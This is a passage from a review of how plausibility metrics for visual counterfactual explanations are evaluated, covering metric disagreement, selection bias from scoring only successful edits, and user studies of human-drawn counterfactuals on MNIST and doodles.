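| Method | Size of edit (Euclidean) | IM1 (lower is better) | IM2 (lower is better) | "Implausibility" as similarity (higher is better) | Moran's I (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C-Min-Edit | 15.7 | 3.31 | 0.109 | 0.56 | 0.69 |
| Min-Edit | 15.8 | 3.46 | 0.108 | 0.57 | 0.70 |
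| PIECE | 15.5 | 3.03 | 0.088 | 0.57 | 0.70 |
| alibi-CF | 5.4 | 1.60 | 0.111 | 0.50 | 0.68 |
| alibi-Proto-CF | 23.7 | 1.08 | 0.253 | 0.14 | 0.50 |

Alibi-Proto-CF ranks first on IM1 but last on the other three measures of plausibility. Its lead on IM1 is weak evidence of plausibility, because the method minimises an autoencoder's error during its search and the same researchers introduced both the method and IM1. If its images often contain checkerboard patterns like the one in the example, IM1 may also be failing to detect them.

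The averages for IM1 are also unreliable. The standard deviation for each GAN method is about 10, three times the average, so a few extreme ratios could explain the difference from the other methods. Averaging ratios also introduces bias. An image with errors of 2 and 1 scores 2, and one with errors of 1 and 2 scores 0.5, so their average is 1.25 even though the two classes have the same total error.

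The three GAN methods have almost the same similarity and Moran's I scores as each other on both MNIST and CIFAR-10. This suggests that both scores depend more on the generator than on how each method searches it. The similarity score doesn't distinguish well between methods. alibi-CF changes the digits only about a third as much as the GAN methods do, but its images are nearly as similar to the target class as theirs. All the digits are bright strokes on a black background, so even a 7 has a lot in common with a 3.

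On CIFAR-10, every method's average similarity was between −0.007 and 0.011. Kareem and colleagues take the lower scores as a sign that high success on this dataset does not mean better explanations. But without a baseline score for real images, a similarity near zero does not show that the counterfactuals are implausible, because two real photographs of ships can also differ in almost every local pattern.

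The team also computed rank correlations across all the methods, on 22,877 images for MNIST and 12,353 for CIFAR-10. Low IM1 and high similarity are both good, so a negative correlation would indicate that the two metrics agree. Moran's I agrees with similarity when their correlation is positive.

| Measures compared | Sign if they agree | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IM1 and similarity | Negative | 0.014 | −0.066 |
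| Moran's I and similarity | Positive | 0.262 | 0.17 |

IM1 and similarity are almost unrelated, and on MNIST the correlation has the wrong sign. All four correlations are statistically significant, but with so many images, even weak correlations would be. The highest, 0.262, means that one ranking accounts for only about 7% of the variation in the other. Kareem and colleagues note that the agreement between Moran's I and similarity seems to come from alibi-Proto-CF, whose images form a separate cluster with poor scores on both. They found no clear pattern within the other methods.

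The four measures can still be useful despite agreeing only weakly, because they test different properties. IM1 measures how well an image fits the new class relative to the old one, the similarity score measures its resemblance to typical examples, and Moran's I measures its smoothness. An image can have any of these properties without the others. None of these three measures tests strong decision relevance, which Bender and colleagues designed the non-adversarial rate to test.

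### Scoring only the successes

A plausibility score usually covers only the images for which a method managed to change the classifier's prediction. If one method succeeds only on easy images, its average can look better for that reason alone.

| | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| Images flipped | 95 | 30 |
| Mean implausibility of all its flips | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Mean on the 30 images that both flipped | 0.8 | 1.0 |

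A does better than B on the images that both can flip, even though B's overall average is twice as good. A's average is worse because it includes another 65 images, with a mean of about 2.55, for which B produced nothing. If A also produced nothing for those 65 images, its published score would improve from 2.0 to 0.8, but its users would get fewer explanations.

The MNIST averages may be affected by which images each method managed to flip. PIECE scores slightly better than C-Min-Edit on every measure in the table, but it reached 27.2% of its targets, while C-Min-Edit reached 68.7%. PIECE also did best on pairs such as 4 and 9, where a small edit can be enough. The two methods differ by 0.01 in similarity, and a difference in which images they flipped could easily produce that gap. We cannot tell from the published averages whether PIECE makes better edits or succeeded on easier images.

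Comparing methods only on the images that all of them flipped removes this bias, but it also removes the hard cases, where the methods differ most. Including the failures doesn't work for every measure either. In the comparison of zebras and sorrels, for instance, leaving a photograph unchanged would have improved FID. A fairer report would give the flip rate, the scores on shared successes, and the share of all attempts that both flipped and passed a fixed test of plausibility. A method could not raise that last figure by failing on difficult images.

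### Images with known attributes

In *Explaining Visual Counterfactual Explainers*, Velazquez, Rodriguez and colleagues (2023) had earlier objected that existing measures did not reflect how useful an explanation is to its users. They also criticised the routine use of CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces, for testing. Its labels leave out much of what is in each picture, and some, such as "attractive", are subjective. Without a label for lighting, for example, a researcher cannot measure whether an edit changes it.

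Their benchmark uses artificial images of letters and other characters, with labels that describe each image completely, including its font, rotation and scale. Researchers can control how many attributes correlate and how strongly. They can also check which attributes an edit changed, much as Bender and colleagues later did with a square on a plain background. Kareem and colleagues point out that the benchmark uses a single artificial data set and does not cover every decision boundary. It also does not measure how well a method finds unlabelled shortcuts in real photographs.

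Researchers can also use artificial images to test what people learn from an explanation. In the study *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?*, 240 people tried to work out which attributes influenced a classifier's predictions, and the researchers checked their answers against the truth. Participants who only compared images with the classifier's predictions did better than those who received concept-based explanations. This baseline is important because people may learn something from any set of examples.

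### What people draw

Kareem and colleagues suggest that reliable judgements of plausibility may need human validation. In *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images*, Delaney and colleagues (2022) asked people to make counterfactual images. They gave 42 computer science students 50 MNIST digits that a network had misclassified. Students saw each digit with the network's answer and the correct answer, then edited the image to help the network label it correctly. Half of the students were also told to make the smallest possible changes.

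In a pilot, five people edited 30 misclassified doodles of bicycles, giraffes, helicopters, mushrooms and pizzas. Four methods, Min-Edit, VLK, CEM and REVISE, produced counterfactuals for the same digits and doodles. Delaney and colleagues use the name Min-Edit for a pixel search like alibi-CF, not the GAN search of the same name. VLK is the prototype method in Alibi, CEM makes sparse pixel changes and uses an autoencoder to keep them realistic, and REVISE searches an autoencoder's latent space.

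On the digits, people made larger edits than Min-Edit, CEM and VLK, even when told to make the smallest edits possible. REVISE's edits were about as large as people's, measured by Euclidean distance. People also added strokes more often than they erased them. When the network misclassified a helicopter as a mushroom, people drew rotor blades, while the methods made small pixel changes that were hard to see.

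The table gives the scores for digits, followed by those for doodles:

| Maker of the images | Classifier's average confidence | IM1 (lower is better) | Closeness to neighbouring data (higher is better) | Value as training examples (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Min-Edit | 0.62, 0.34 | 1.01, 1.06 | 0.04, 0.00 | 42.7%, 41.3% |
| CEM | 0.59, 0.19 | 1.00, 1.10 | 0.04, 0.00 | 43.2%, 41.5% |
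| VLK | 0.66, 0.31 | 1.01, 1.03 | 0.08, 0.06 | 49.3%, 45.9% |
| REVISE | 0.33, 0.16 | 1.04, 0.99 | 0.32, 0.12 | 45.8%, 49.4% |
| People | 0.94, 0.71 | 0.98, 1.02 | 0.06, 0.05 | 50.1%, 56.0% |

The confidence is an average over repeated runs with random units of the network switched off. The last column gives the accuracy of a simple classifier trained only on the counterfactuals, as a percentage of the accuracy of one trained on carefully chosen real examples. The classifier trained on real digits was 75.6% accurate, so a score of 50.1% corresponds to an accuracy of about 38%.

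The classifier was clearly most confident on people's images, which were also clearly the best training examples for doodles. On other measures, their lead was small or absent. VLK's digits were nearly as good for training, and REVISE's images scored best on closeness to neighbouring data, although the classifier was least confident on them.

Delaney and colleagues had one machine image for each item but up to 42 human ones, so they averaged the human images into a single picture. This makes the result on edit size more secure, because the distance from the original to an average picture cannot exceed the average distance to the individual pictures. People's actual edits were therefore, on average, at least as large as reported. The effect on the other scores is harder to predict, because averaging removes individual quirks and may bring the picture closer to a typical member of the class.

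The task probably also encouraged large edits. The target was always the correct digit, so people were turning a badly written 5 into a clear 5 and had no reason to stop at the classifier's decision boundary. As the paper describes it, the tool did not show them how the classifier responded to their edits, so a large correction was the safe choice. These results may not apply to turning a well-written 7 into a 3.

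The choice of target could also help explain why the prototype method's results differed so much between the two studies. Delaney and colleagues found that its edits were smaller than people's and often barely visible. Kareem and colleagues, who requested every class, found that its edits were the largest of the five methods and that some contained obvious artefacts. The studies also used different settings, but a misread 5 probably needs a much smaller change to be classified as a 5 than as a 0.

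Delaney and colleagues treat the human images as ground truth and conclude that people prefer explanations close to a typical example of the new class. But the study recorded what people drew. It did not measure which explanations they preferred or learned from, or test whether the drawings revealed what the classifier uses. A person who draws rotor blades shows what they expect of a helicopter. If the classifier had mistaken the helicopter for a mushroom because of the thickness of one line, a less attractive edit to that line would explain the error better.

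Evidence on what people learn from counterfactual images is limited. Delaney and colleagues cite a survey in which only 7% of papers on counterfactual methods compared competing algorithms in user tests. They also review an experiment in which 1,150 people drew doodles for a classifier to recognise. When the classifier made a mistake, examples of the intended object improved people's understanding, but similar examples from other classes did not. Another study reported good results for a counterfactual method on images, but it split 20 experts among ten conditions, so each expert result came from only two people.

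Newer studies ask people to rate counterfactual explanations. Liedeker, Ell and colleagues (2026) collected ratings of explanations from three data sets and related them to the standard measures, because researchers rarely check those measures against human judgement. *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities* (2025) draws on ratings by 206 people, who judged 30 counterfactual scenarios for qualities such as feasibility, trust and overall satisfaction. Those scenarios came from tables of attributes, not images. Checking a face or an X-ray for an implausible change is a different task from reading a table, where a negative income can be rejected at once.
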